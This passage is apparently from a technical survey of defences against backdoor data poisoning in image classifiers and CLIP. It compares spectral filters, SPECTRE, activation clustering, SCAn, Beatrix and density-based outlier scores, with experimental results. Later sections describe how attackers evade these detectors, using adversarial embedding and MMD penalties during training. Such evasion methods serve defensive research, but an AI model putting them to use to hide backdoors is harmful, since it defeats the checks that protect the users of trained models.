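Splitting the poisoned images among several triggers makes each trigger less reliable, because the network sees fewer examples of it. When Hayase and colleagues divided 500 poisoned images among three triggers, a single trigger worked 74% of the time, and all three shown together worked 99% of the time.

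### SPECTRE step by step

*SPECTRE* combines robust whitening with a score that can draw on several directions:

1. Record one layer's activations for the pictures with the suspect label, as in the 2018 filter. On CIFAR-10 these are vectors of 4,096 numbers.
2. Subtract the mean and keep only the top k singular directions, which shortens each vector to k numbers.
3. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with the robust method.
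4. Whiten all the vectors with those estimates.
5. Give each picture a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
6. Remove the highest-scoring pictures by the same 1.5 rule as the 2018 filter, and retrain.

The QUE score, which Dong and colleagues invented, is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q),  with  Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened pool, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The score is a weighted average of a picture's squared distances along the pool's principal directions. A direction with variance λ gets a weight of exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)), so directions with the clean variance of 1 get a weight of 1 and the top direction gets e^α.

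At α = 0 all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared length of the whitened vector divided by k. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the top direction, and the score approaches the squared projection that the 2018 filter uses. Hayase and colleagues set α = 4, a rule of thumb from Dong and colleagues, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a clean one. The name comes from a measure of entropy for matrices, under which Q divided by its trace is the best compromise between concentrating the weight on high-variance directions and spreading it over many.

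Squared length can fail because uninformative directions dilute the useful ones. Suppose the two-number example had 98 more directions, each with a variance of 1 in both groups, so that 99 of its 100 directions were uninformative. At α = 0, the average score is 1.32 for poisoned pictures and 1.00 for clean ones. The clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the groups overlap. At α = 4, the averages are about 12.6 and 1.0.

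Projection onto the top direction can also fail. With 500 poisoned images and one trigger, Hayase and colleagues found that the whitened poison varied a lot in many directions, and that the top direction was 36 degrees from the line between the two group means. The table gives the number of poisoned images left after filtering with each score.

| Attack | Squared length (α = 0) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction (α = ∞) |
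|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 500 pictures | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two triggers, 250 pictures | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three triggers, 62 pictures | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the table, the intermediate value α = 4 never does worse than either extreme, but the exact value of α matters less than the table suggests. In the main experiments, the same method left 13 poisoned pictures in the two-trigger case, compared with 30 in the table, and this gap is about as large as those between neighbouring values of α. The number of directions that matter depends on the amount of poison as well as the number of triggers. With three triggers and only 62 poisoned pictures, the top direction alone did as well as any score, because the poison stood out in just one direction.

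### The low-poison gap

Hayase and colleagues compared their method, SPECTRE, with the 2018 filter on CIFAR-10. The poisoned pictures showed trucks labelled "deer", with a changed pixel as the trigger, and were mixed with 5,000 clean pictures of deer. With a single trigger, the attack needed about 64 poisoned pictures to be effective. The 2018 filter removed the backdoor when there were about 512 or more, but failed between about 64 and 256. SPECTRE removed it in all of these cases. The table shows some of the results, with all of the triggers present at test time.

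| Triggers | Poisoned pictures | Attack success, no defence | Removed by 2018 filter | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
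| 2 | 250 | 88.8% | 9 | 81.7% | 237 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 0 | 36.7% | 241 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images and one trigger, the 2018 filter removed only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean data, but each figure comes from one training run, so chance may account for much of the increase. In the last row, the success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7% even though the filter removed no poison. SPECTRE's advantage, however, is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

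The threshold of 512 is specific to this pair of classes and this trigger. On nine other pairs, with 500 poisoned pictures and one trigger, the 2018 filter cut the attack's success rate to below 5% in only three cases. In the other six, the attack still succeeded between 36% and 99% of the time. When the trigger was a faint periodic pattern, the filter caught 19 of 500 poisoned pictures and SPECTRE caught 493. Tran and colleagues got much better results with the filter, perhaps partly because they chose the layer on which it worked best on average.

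Hayase and colleagues tested which steps of their method matter by leaving some out. Of 125 poisoned images with one trigger, the method caught none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Ordinary whitening did better here than Wang and colleagues' proof might suggest. The proof concerns scores along the top direction, and a score that sums many directions can still detect poison that lies far enough away. Ordinary whitening was also enough for some clean-label attacks, but it caught none of the 125 poisoned images in a periodic attack with two triggers, where robust whitening caught 124.

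Filters for models that write or analyse code have a similar weakness. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the outlier score needs many singular vectors at low poisoning rates but only a few at high rates. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), which covers attacks without an explicit trigger, detection improved in two of three models as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 20%. Even then, the best F1 score was 0.34, where 1 means no missed poison and no false alarms.

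### Where robust estimation runs out

The accuracy guarantee for the covariance estimate assumes that clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Wang and colleagues used this guarantee to give the first theoretical justification for SPECTRE. They also assume that the poisoned group is Gaussian and varies less than the clean group in every direction. The distance between the group means, in whitened units, must be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ < 1 bounds the poison's relative variance. If the pool is large enough, the filter then reduces the poisoned fraction from ε to a constant times ε³, or to any higher power of ε if the constant in the distance requirement is larger.

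This requirement is much weaker than the 2018 lemma's. In the two-number example, that lemma requires the poison to be about 110 units from the clean mean, because it compares the distance with the largest clean variance. Its requirement also grows by a factor of 3.2 when ε falls from 10% to 1%, while √(log(1/ε)) grows by a factor of only 1.4. However, Wang and colleagues do not give their constants, and they analyse the score at α = ∞, whereas SPECTRE uses α = 4.

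The theoretical guarantee also requires far more data than a class provides. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, estimating a covariance in d dimensions takes about d²/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.05, this is about 6.7 billion samples for 4,096 dimensions and one million if the activations are reduced to 50 dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. SPECTRE's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore an experimental result that the guarantee does not cover, as was the 2018 filter's.

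The number of dimensions kept, k, is hard to choose. If k is too small, the method may discard the low-variance direction that contains the poison before whitening can amplify it. If k is too large, the retained directions include some in which clean activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the robust estimate breaks down. Hayase and colleagues found that one clean-label attack required a k of at most 55, while a two-trigger attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85, so no fixed k works for both.

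They solve this by running the filter for each candidate k, computing the covariance of the pictures that remain, whitening the whole pool with it, and keeping the k that gives the highest average QUE score. The average rises when the filter has removed the poison, because the poisoned pictures then stand out against a clean covariance. Any poison that remains inflates the covariance, which makes the poisoned pictures harder to detect. Across the attacks they tested, this rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

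The same average also correctly identified the target class for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. The defender can then filter only that class.

Removing nearly all the poison may not be enough if training continues indefinitely. Wang and colleagues adapted SPECTRE to federated learning on handwritten characters, with 3% of users malicious in each round. A little poison got past the filter every time, and over 12,000 rounds the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The same happened with every other existing defence they tried.

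SPECTRE also failed in some ordinary tests. When Hayase and colleagues labelled pictures of dogs as cats, using three triggers, it caught one of the 125 poisoned pictures, and the attack still worked 67% of the time after retraining. With 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks, it caught 374, but the attack still worked 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the poisoned and clean pictures at an earlier layer, leaving little difference for whitening to amplify in the activations they inspected.

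## Clustering, two-group tests and local density

Spectral filters require the defender to guess how many images to remove. Clustering can avoid this guess if the poisoned images in a class lie apart from the clean ones. An algorithm can then split the class in two, and the defender only has to decide whether one of the parts is poisoned.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering, the 2018 method of Chen and colleagues, has five steps:

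1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training picture.
2. Sort the activations by class.
3. Reduce each picture's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
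5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Step 3 is necessary because distance becomes a less reliable measure of similarity as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues got much the same results with 6, 10 or 14 components.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the method depends on step 5, for which Chen and colleagues proposed three rules. The rule that takes the least compute looks at the clusters' relative sizes. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned samples landed in a cluster of their own, so a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15, while clean classes split closer to half and half. The defender decides what share of a class an attacker could plausibly poison and treats any smaller cluster as poison.

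Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the overall score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the smaller cluster as poison when the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

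Exclusionary reclassification takes more computation than the other rules. The defender trains a new network without the cluster being tested, then uses it to classify the pictures in that cluster. If more of them receive their training label than any other single label, the defender treats the cluster as clean. Poisoned pictures fail this test because the new network has not learned the trigger, so it classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

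The rules gave different results on a class of warning signs, 30% of which was poison made from stop signs and speed limits. Its clusters split 71 to 29, close to the 70 to 30 split in two clean classes of handwritten digits, and its silhouette score was 0.09, the same as when the class was clean. Only reclassification clearly distinguished the poisoned class from the clean one. About 100 pictures in the removed cluster went to another class for every one that kept its label, whereas in the clean version of the class nearly six kept their label for every one that did not. Chen and colleagues recommend this rule, which was right on all ten classes they examined, although it needs a training run for each suspect cluster.

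K-means can separate poisoned from clean pictures even when the clean ones fall into natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and k-means separated the two groups with 99.9% accuracy. In their explanation, the network did not have to distinguish 7s from 8s, which shared a label, but it did have to distinguish both from 4s, and a poisoned 4 still activates the network partly as a clean 4 does.

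These tests were fairly easy, with at least 10% of the target class poisoned. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) compared their own detector with activation clustering on CIFAR-10. They used 18 attacks with faint or tiny triggers, each with 500 to 600 poisoned images, still about a tenth of the class. They tuned the silhouette threshold in favour of activation clustering, choosing the value that caught the most attacks without a false alarm on clean data.

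On a wide version of the ResNet, that threshold was 0.52, and the method still missed many of the attacks. A lower threshold would have caught more, so some clean classes must have scored around 0.5, far above the thresholds of 0.10 to 0.15 that worked for digits and road signs. A defender without clean data cannot know which threshold to use.

The quality of the clusters also depended on the network. When Xiang and colleagues gave the method the poisoned class, it caught 79% to 99% of the poisoned pictures on the wide network. On a narrow one, in the worst case, it caught only 23% and flagged 42% of the clean pictures, so k-means had evidently split the class by something other than the trigger.

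Poison and clean pictures may not form exactly two clusters, so a variant called cluster impurity uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. The defender then blurs the pictures in each cluster. Blurring tends to destroy a faint trigger, so the network's predicted label changes for many pictures in a poisoned cluster. On the wide network, however, the criterion found only one cluster in every class, and the variant detected none of the 18 attacks.

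### One group or two

Activation clustering examines each class in isolation, so it has no measure of how much a clean class normally varies. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, estimated this from clean pictures of all classes together. They write the activations r of a picture in class t as

r = μ_t + e,

where μ_t is the identity of the class and e is the variation within it. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation is pose, lighting and expression. Their main assumption is that e has the same distribution in every class, a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix S. An attacker who poisons one class can distort that class's activations but has little influence on S.

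Their detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), then tests each class for a second group:

1. Estimate S from a small set of clean pictures.
2. Fit a single centre μ_t to the class.
3. Divide the class at random into two groups and estimate a centre for each, μ₁ and μ₂. Reassign each picture to the group that fits it better, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Compute how much better two centres fit than one.
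5. Compare the result with those of the other classes.

The measure in step 4 is a likelihood ratio, which under the Gaussian assumption becomes

J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)].

The sum runs over all pictures in the class, and μ_j is the centre of the group that a picture belongs to. Each term is a squared distance in whitened units, so J is the total reduction in squared distance when the class has two centres instead of one.

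*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the value of J when the split is correct. With n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned pictures, N in total, J is (n₁n₂/N)δ², where δ is the whitened distance between the two group means. In terms of the pool fraction ε, this is Nε(1−ε)δ², which is N times the variance that the poison adds in whitened space, familiar from the spectral signature.

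In a class of 5,000 pictures with δ = 3, J is about 2,100 when 250 pictures are poisoned but only about 220 when 25 are. This dependence on the number of poisoned pictures is a drawback in input screening, where triggered pictures arrive one at a time. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs to see about 50 triggered pictures before it can reliably detect later ones. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could by then have got past an authentication system dozens of times.

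J means little by itself, because two centres nearly always fit better than one, even in a clean class. Step 5 therefore measures how far each class's J lies from the median over all classes, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median, rescaled to match a standard deviation). SCAn flags a class if the result exceeds e² (about 7.4).

With only two classes, this rule can never flag either one. The median of two values is their midpoint, so both classes lie equally far from it and score 0.67 whatever the data. In a test on pictures of dogs and fish, Tang and colleagues compared the raw values of J instead, and J was far higher for the poisoned class.

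A similar problem arises when the attacker targets many classes, since the median is a reliable baseline only if most classes are clean. SCAn began to miss infected classes when eight triggers each had a different target. More clean data fixed this as long as fewer than half of the classes were infected. When more than half were infected on a 1,000-class dataset, the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about five percentage points.

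Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering on 1,376 backdoored networks trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs with 43 classes. With ordinary triggers, both methods could catch 95% of infected classes without flagging any clean ones. With triggers that worked only on images from one class, at the same detection rate, activation clustering flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15%.

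SCAn had 1,000 clean images for these tests. In other experiments, clean data equal to 0.3% of the training set was enough, and the estimate of S was still usable when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images carried the trigger.

The assumption that all classes vary alike is plausible for faces and road signs, which change mainly with pose and lighting. It is less obvious for a class such as "pets". Even among faces, Tang and colleagues noticed that classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though well below the infected ones.

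### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

SCAn can only detect poisoned pictures if their mean activation differs from that of the clean pictures. If δ is zero, J is zero no matter how many pictures are poisoned. Some attacks use a second network to generate a different trigger for every picture, and a trigger made for one picture does not work on another. Ma and colleagues argue that the means of the two groups differ much less under these attacks. They also tested whether activations follow a Gaussian distribution under such an attack, and about 60% did not.

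The Beatrix detector measures how activations occur together. A convolutional layer has many channels, and each channel records how strongly one feature is present at every position in the picture. Suppose there are two channels, A and B, and two positions, left and right. In a clean picture, A is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and B is the reverse. In a poisoned picture, both are 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Each channel averages 0.5 in both pictures, so a detector that uses only the averages cannot tell them apart.

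The Gram matrix can. Its entry for a pair of channels is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their values. For A and B this is 0 in the clean picture and 1 in the poisoned one. In matrix form, if v has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is G = vvᵀ. Ma and colleagues also use higher orders,

G^p = (v^p (v^p)ᵀ)^(1/p),

which raise every activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards. This gives strong activations more weight. False alarms stopped falling at about the fourth order.

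The procedure for one picture is:

1. Compute the Gram matrices of about 30 clean pictures from each class, for orders 1 to 4.
2. For each entry, find the median over the clean pictures of a class and the median absolute deviation, and accept any value within 10 deviations of the median.
3. Compute the same entries for the new picture and compare them with the limits for its predicted class. An entry inside the limits scores 0, and an entry outside scores its distance from the nearer limit, divided by that limit.
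4. Average the scores over all entries, and flag the picture if the average is higher than for, say, 95% of held-out clean pictures.

Beatrix also identified the infected class with only 8 clean pictures per class, and with 30 of which 5 were poisoned.

To decide whether a class is infected, Beatrix compares the flagged pictures in the class with the rest using a kernel two-sample test. The test measures whether pictures resemble others in their own group more than pictures in the other group, and it does not assume that either group has a particular distribution. The final step again compares classes by their distance from the median, so it fails when most classes are infected.

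Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix, SCAn and activation clustering on GTSRB against per-image triggers, using their own implementations of the last two. Beatrix reached an F1 score of 0.91 in identifying infected classes, SCAn 0.37 and activation clustering 0.11. When every poisoned image carried the same trigger, the scores were 0.97, 0.96 and 0.93. On CIFAR-10, they tested only ten networks with per-image triggers. Beatrix found the infected class in all ten, with two false alarms, and SCAn found it in four.

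An ablation supports the criticism of Gaussian assumptions. When Ma and colleagues replaced the kernel test with a distance that treats both groups as Gaussian, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.15.

An attacker who controls training can weaken Beatrix by adding a penalty that pulls the Gram matrices of poisoned pictures towards those of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1%, Beatrix caught 52% of triggered pictures under a moderate penalty and 14% under a stronger one. Ma and colleagues stress that the attack damaged the network, whose clean accuracy fell to 69.5% under the stronger penalty. Under the moderate penalty, though, clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four points below the same attack without a penalty, a loss some attackers would accept.

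### Density around each picture

Clustering, SCAn and Beatrix all need classes, but some training sets have none. CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user compares its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a banana". *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) notes that poisoning 0.01% of the pairs is enough for a nearly perfect backdoor. It cites an estimate that an attacker could poison that much of a web dataset by spending $10 on expired domains, since such datasets are often lists of links.

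Their detector trains CLIP on the suspect data. Then, for each picture, it draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and computes their vectors. The picture's score depends on its distance to the nearest of these vectors, whether they come from pictures or captions.

The method needs a random batch because poisoned pictures share a trigger, so in the full dataset they form a tight cluster and have many close neighbours. In a small batch, a poisoned picture is usually the only poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, for example, a poisoned picture in a batch of 1,024 is alone about 90% of the time. Its nearest neighbours are then clean pictures, which are far away. The method therefore relies on the poison being rare, and its accuracy can change as the poisoned share of the batch grows.

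The simplest score is k-dist(q), the distance from a picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 by default. The simplified local outlier factor, SLOF, divides this by the same distance for each of the neighbours and averages the ratios:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q. A value near 1 means that q lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' own, and a larger value means that q is more isolated than they are.

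For example, suppose k = 2, with clean points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a number line and a poisoned point at 10. The two nearest neighbours of the poisoned point are at 4 and 3, so its 2-dist is 7. The 2-dist of the point at 4 is 2, and that of the point at 3 is 1. The SLOF score of the poisoned point is therefore (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25, and the clean point at 2 scores 1.

If we add a second, sparser clean group at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, the point at 120 has a 2-dist of 10, so k-dist ranks it as more suspicious than the poison. Its SLOF score is 1, however, because its neighbours also have a 2-dist of 10.

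DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection) refines SLOF with local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. LID describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r, then LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours for points spread evenly along a line, where LID is 1, and quadruples it for points spread over a plane, where LID is 2. DAO raises each ratio in the SLOF formula to the power of the neighbour's LID:

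DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^LID(o).

On the number line LID is 1, so DAO equals SLOF. If the neighbours had a LID of 2, the poisoned point's DAO score would be (3.5² + 7²)/2, or about 31. The defender can also use a picture's own LID as an outlier score, on the theory that poisoned pictures have higher values.

Huang and colleagues tested these scores on CC3M, a set of image-caption pairs from the web, 2.3 million of which they could still download. They used two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table shows the AUROC for some of the attacks.

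| Encoder | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success | LID | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50 | patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.882 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| ResNet-50 | blended picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.549 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Transformer | patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.454 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
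| Transformer | blended picture | 0.1% | 95.8% | 0.129 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
| Transformer | three triggers, three targets | 0.1% | 36.2% | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

LID is unreliable, and for the blended trigger on the transformer it ranks most poisoned pictures as more normal than clean ones. K-dist, SLOF and DAO are excellent on the ResNet. On the transformer, plain k-dist beats SLOF and DAO in five of the ten attacks, despite the theoretical case for DAO. Huang and colleagues suggest finding the poison with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

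Even on the ResNet, with the patch in 0.01% of the pictures, the SLOF threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pictures also flags 0.25% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 2.3 million, it flags about 5,700 clean pictures and 220 poisoned ones.

### Cleaning a web dataset

Huang and colleagues accepted the false alarms, removed the 10% of CC3M with the highest DAO scores (about 230,000 pictures), and retrained. The patch trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Accuracy was low throughout because the encoders were trained on little data by CLIP's standards and had to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The success rate fell below 1% for most other triggers, but was 9.6% for a photographic filter and 15% for the attack with three triggers and three targets. Adding another training objective brought both below 0.5%.

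Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two detectors designed for backdoors in ordinary classifiers. The 15 minutes do not include training the first CLIP model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four GPUs. A defender who also has to retrain the model has to do this training twice.

The removal did so little harm partly because much of what it removed was useless. Among the highest-scoring images in the original CC3M, which they had not poisoned, Huang and colleagues found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing images.

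They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the dataset, that all had the same caption. This is more than enough repetition to plant a backdoor, so they checked whether there was one. They used optimisation to recover a pattern that made a model associate any picture with the cake caption, and pasted it onto ImageNet test pictures. It worked on 92.4% of them with their own CLIP model. A pattern recovered from a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger relative of CC3M, worked on 98.9%.

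Optimisation can sometimes find such a pattern for a caption that has no backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure for a caption about great white sharks, and the patterns worked on 45% and 13% of pictures in two runs. The comparison favours the cake, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake while the shark searches started from random noise. The evidence for an accidental backdoor is strong but would be stronger with a control that started from a picture of a shark.

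### Where each method gets its baseline

The methods differ most in what they compare a picture with, and therefore in what an attacker would have to influence.

| Method | Baseline | Needs clean data? | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | The other cluster in the same class | No, though clean data help to set the silhouette threshold | A group: one cluster within a class |
| SCAn | Within-class variation, estimated from clean pictures, and the scores of the other classes | Yes: 1,000 pictures in the main comparison | A group: one class, tested for a second group |
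| Beatrix | Gram matrices of clean pictures with the same label | Yes: about 30 pictures per class | One sample, with an optional test of the whole class |
| k-dist, SLOF, DAO and LID | A random batch of the suspect data | No | One sample |

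## Whether poisoned samples must be outliers

Outlier detection helps only if the activations of poisoned images lie some distance from the detector's baseline. An attacker can try to prevent this by changing how the network trains or by choosing the poisoned images more carefully.

### Why training tends to separate them

Tran and colleagues argued in 2018 that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the amplification through gradients, the changes in the weights that would reduce the error on each picture. Poisoned pictures share a trigger and a label, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction and add up, while the gradients of clean pictures partly cancel because the pictures vary. For example, 100 gradients of length 1 add up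 to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues attached a small two-layer branch to a deeper network and trained the two together. Early in training, the small branch responded to triggers more often than the deep network and classified clean images less accurately. The gradients in the two were equally large at first. Within six passes through the data, the small branch's gradients on poisoned images were more than 20 times as large as the deep network's for a BadNets patch, and more than 1,000 times as large for two clean-label attacks. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1. Part of the effect probably comes from a component in the small branch that helps it focus on a trigger.

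Zhu and colleagues turned this into a defence by discarding the small branch after training, which removed most of what the network had learned about the trigger. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 90.8% to 0.5%. The defence assumes that the trigger is easy to learn, but does not need poisoned pictures to be outliers.

Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, trained backdoored networks with four attacks, four network designs and two datasets, and compared activations at three layers using three measures of distance. In about 70% of the combinations, the poisoned pictures were, by all three measures, further from the clean pictures of the target class than the nearest other class was.

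The evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues plotted the activations of images with a BadNets patch and described them as highly entangled with the clean ones when the network was trained from scratch. They saw a separate group only when training started from a network pretrained on other images. Reducing many dimensions to two for such plots distorts distances, so the direct measurements deserve more weight.

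Still, separation is a side effect of training that the backdoor does not require. The last layer has to score poisoned images higher for the target class than for any other, and it can do that whether their activations lie far from those of the class's clean images or among them. The usual training loss neither penalises nor rewards a gap between the two groups.

### Attackers who control training

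An attacker who controls training can add a penalty for differences between the activations of poisoned and clean images. Tan and Shokri (2019) did this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, using a method they call adversarial embedding. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the activations whether an image is poisoned, while the classifier learns both to label images as the attacker wants and to make the discriminator fail. This directly targets the assumption that poisoned samples are outliers, because training tries to remove any difference the discriminator can find.

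Tan and Shokri ran their tests on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German road signs, with a white square on 5% of the training pictures. They measured clustering quality with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two clusters match the poisoned and clean groups exactly and about 0 when the split is random. After ordinary backdoor training, the index was at least 0.979, and removing the poisoned cluster and retraining cut the attack success rate to below 2%. The table shows the results for adversarial embedding.

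| Network and dataset | Rand index, ordinary training | Rand index, adversarial embedding | Attack success after activation clustering | Attack success after spectral filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 76.4% | 97.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 74.3% | 90.3% |

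These figures favour activation clustering, because Tan and Shokri always removed the cluster with more poison in it, and a real defender would have to work out which cluster that was. The spectral filter did worse than chance on the first network. The poison made up 31% of the target class, so the 1.5 rule removed about 46% of that class. Removing the same number of pictures at random would have left about 54% of the poison, but the filter left 63%.

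The last row shows that even fairly good clustering may not be enough. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the minority of poisoned images in the wrong cluster is large enough to reinstall the backdoor.

In this experiment the attacker controls training, but the defences are filters for someone who holds the poisoned training set. That person can train their own network on the same data in the ordinary way and filter with its activations instead of the attacker's. Tan and Shokri's baseline amounts to this, and both filters worked there. Adversarial embedding is a much more serious problem for a defender who has only the finished model and wants to screen inputs.

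Xia and colleagues studied that second situation, in which the user receives a network trained elsewhere and has about 200 clean pictures. They replaced the discriminator with a formula, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For clean activations x and poisoned activations y, it is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where k measures the similarity of two activation vectors. If the members of each group resemble one another more than they resemble the other group, the result is large. Suppose, for instance, that every clean picture sits at 0 on a number line and every poisoned one at 3, and that k = exp(−distance²/2). Then MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.011, or about 1.98. Moving the poison to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.24. Beatrix uses a similar comparison to detect poison, whereas here the attacker uses it as a penalty during training.

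The attacker computes the penalty on each training batch by comparing its poisoned pictures with its clean pictures of the target class. After training, the trigger works on a single picture, and the concealment does not depend on which other pictures the network processes with it.

The penalty reduced average clean accuracy and attack success only slightly, from 90.7% to 90.2% and from 99.3% to 99.2%. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, activation clustering's F1 scores at the three layers were 0.98 to 1.00 without the penalty and 0.55 to 0.65 with it. Flagging every image would have scored 0.67. The spectral filter and a third detector, which reconstructs each activation vector from clean ones, declined similarly.

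How well the attack evades detection depends heavily on which layers the attacker penalises. When Xia and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last hidden layer, the three detectors still had F1 scores of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.87 on activations from an earlier layer. A defender can therefore detect an attack hidden in one layer by checking another. Penalising all three layers closed this gap, at least for those layers.

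Xia and colleagues also tried to get the same concealment using data alone. They designed a trigger that kept a clean network's activations close to those of the target class, then trained a new network on pictures carrying it. This did not work well, because training could produce weights that made the task easier and hid the trigger less. Zhu and colleagues also had little success when they designed triggers to defeat their own defence. One trigger worked on 99.99% of pictures without the defence and on none with it, and they concluded that triggers tuned to one network transfer poorly to another. Concealment is harder for an attacker who supplies only data, because they have to influence a training run without seeing it.

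### Attackers who only supply data

Targeted contamination, which Tang and colleagues described in the same paper as SCAn, violates the assumption that the trigger alone decides the label. Its trigger works only on pictures from one source class. Triggered pictures from other classes keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with what the picture shows. The activations of poisoned pictures then reflect both.

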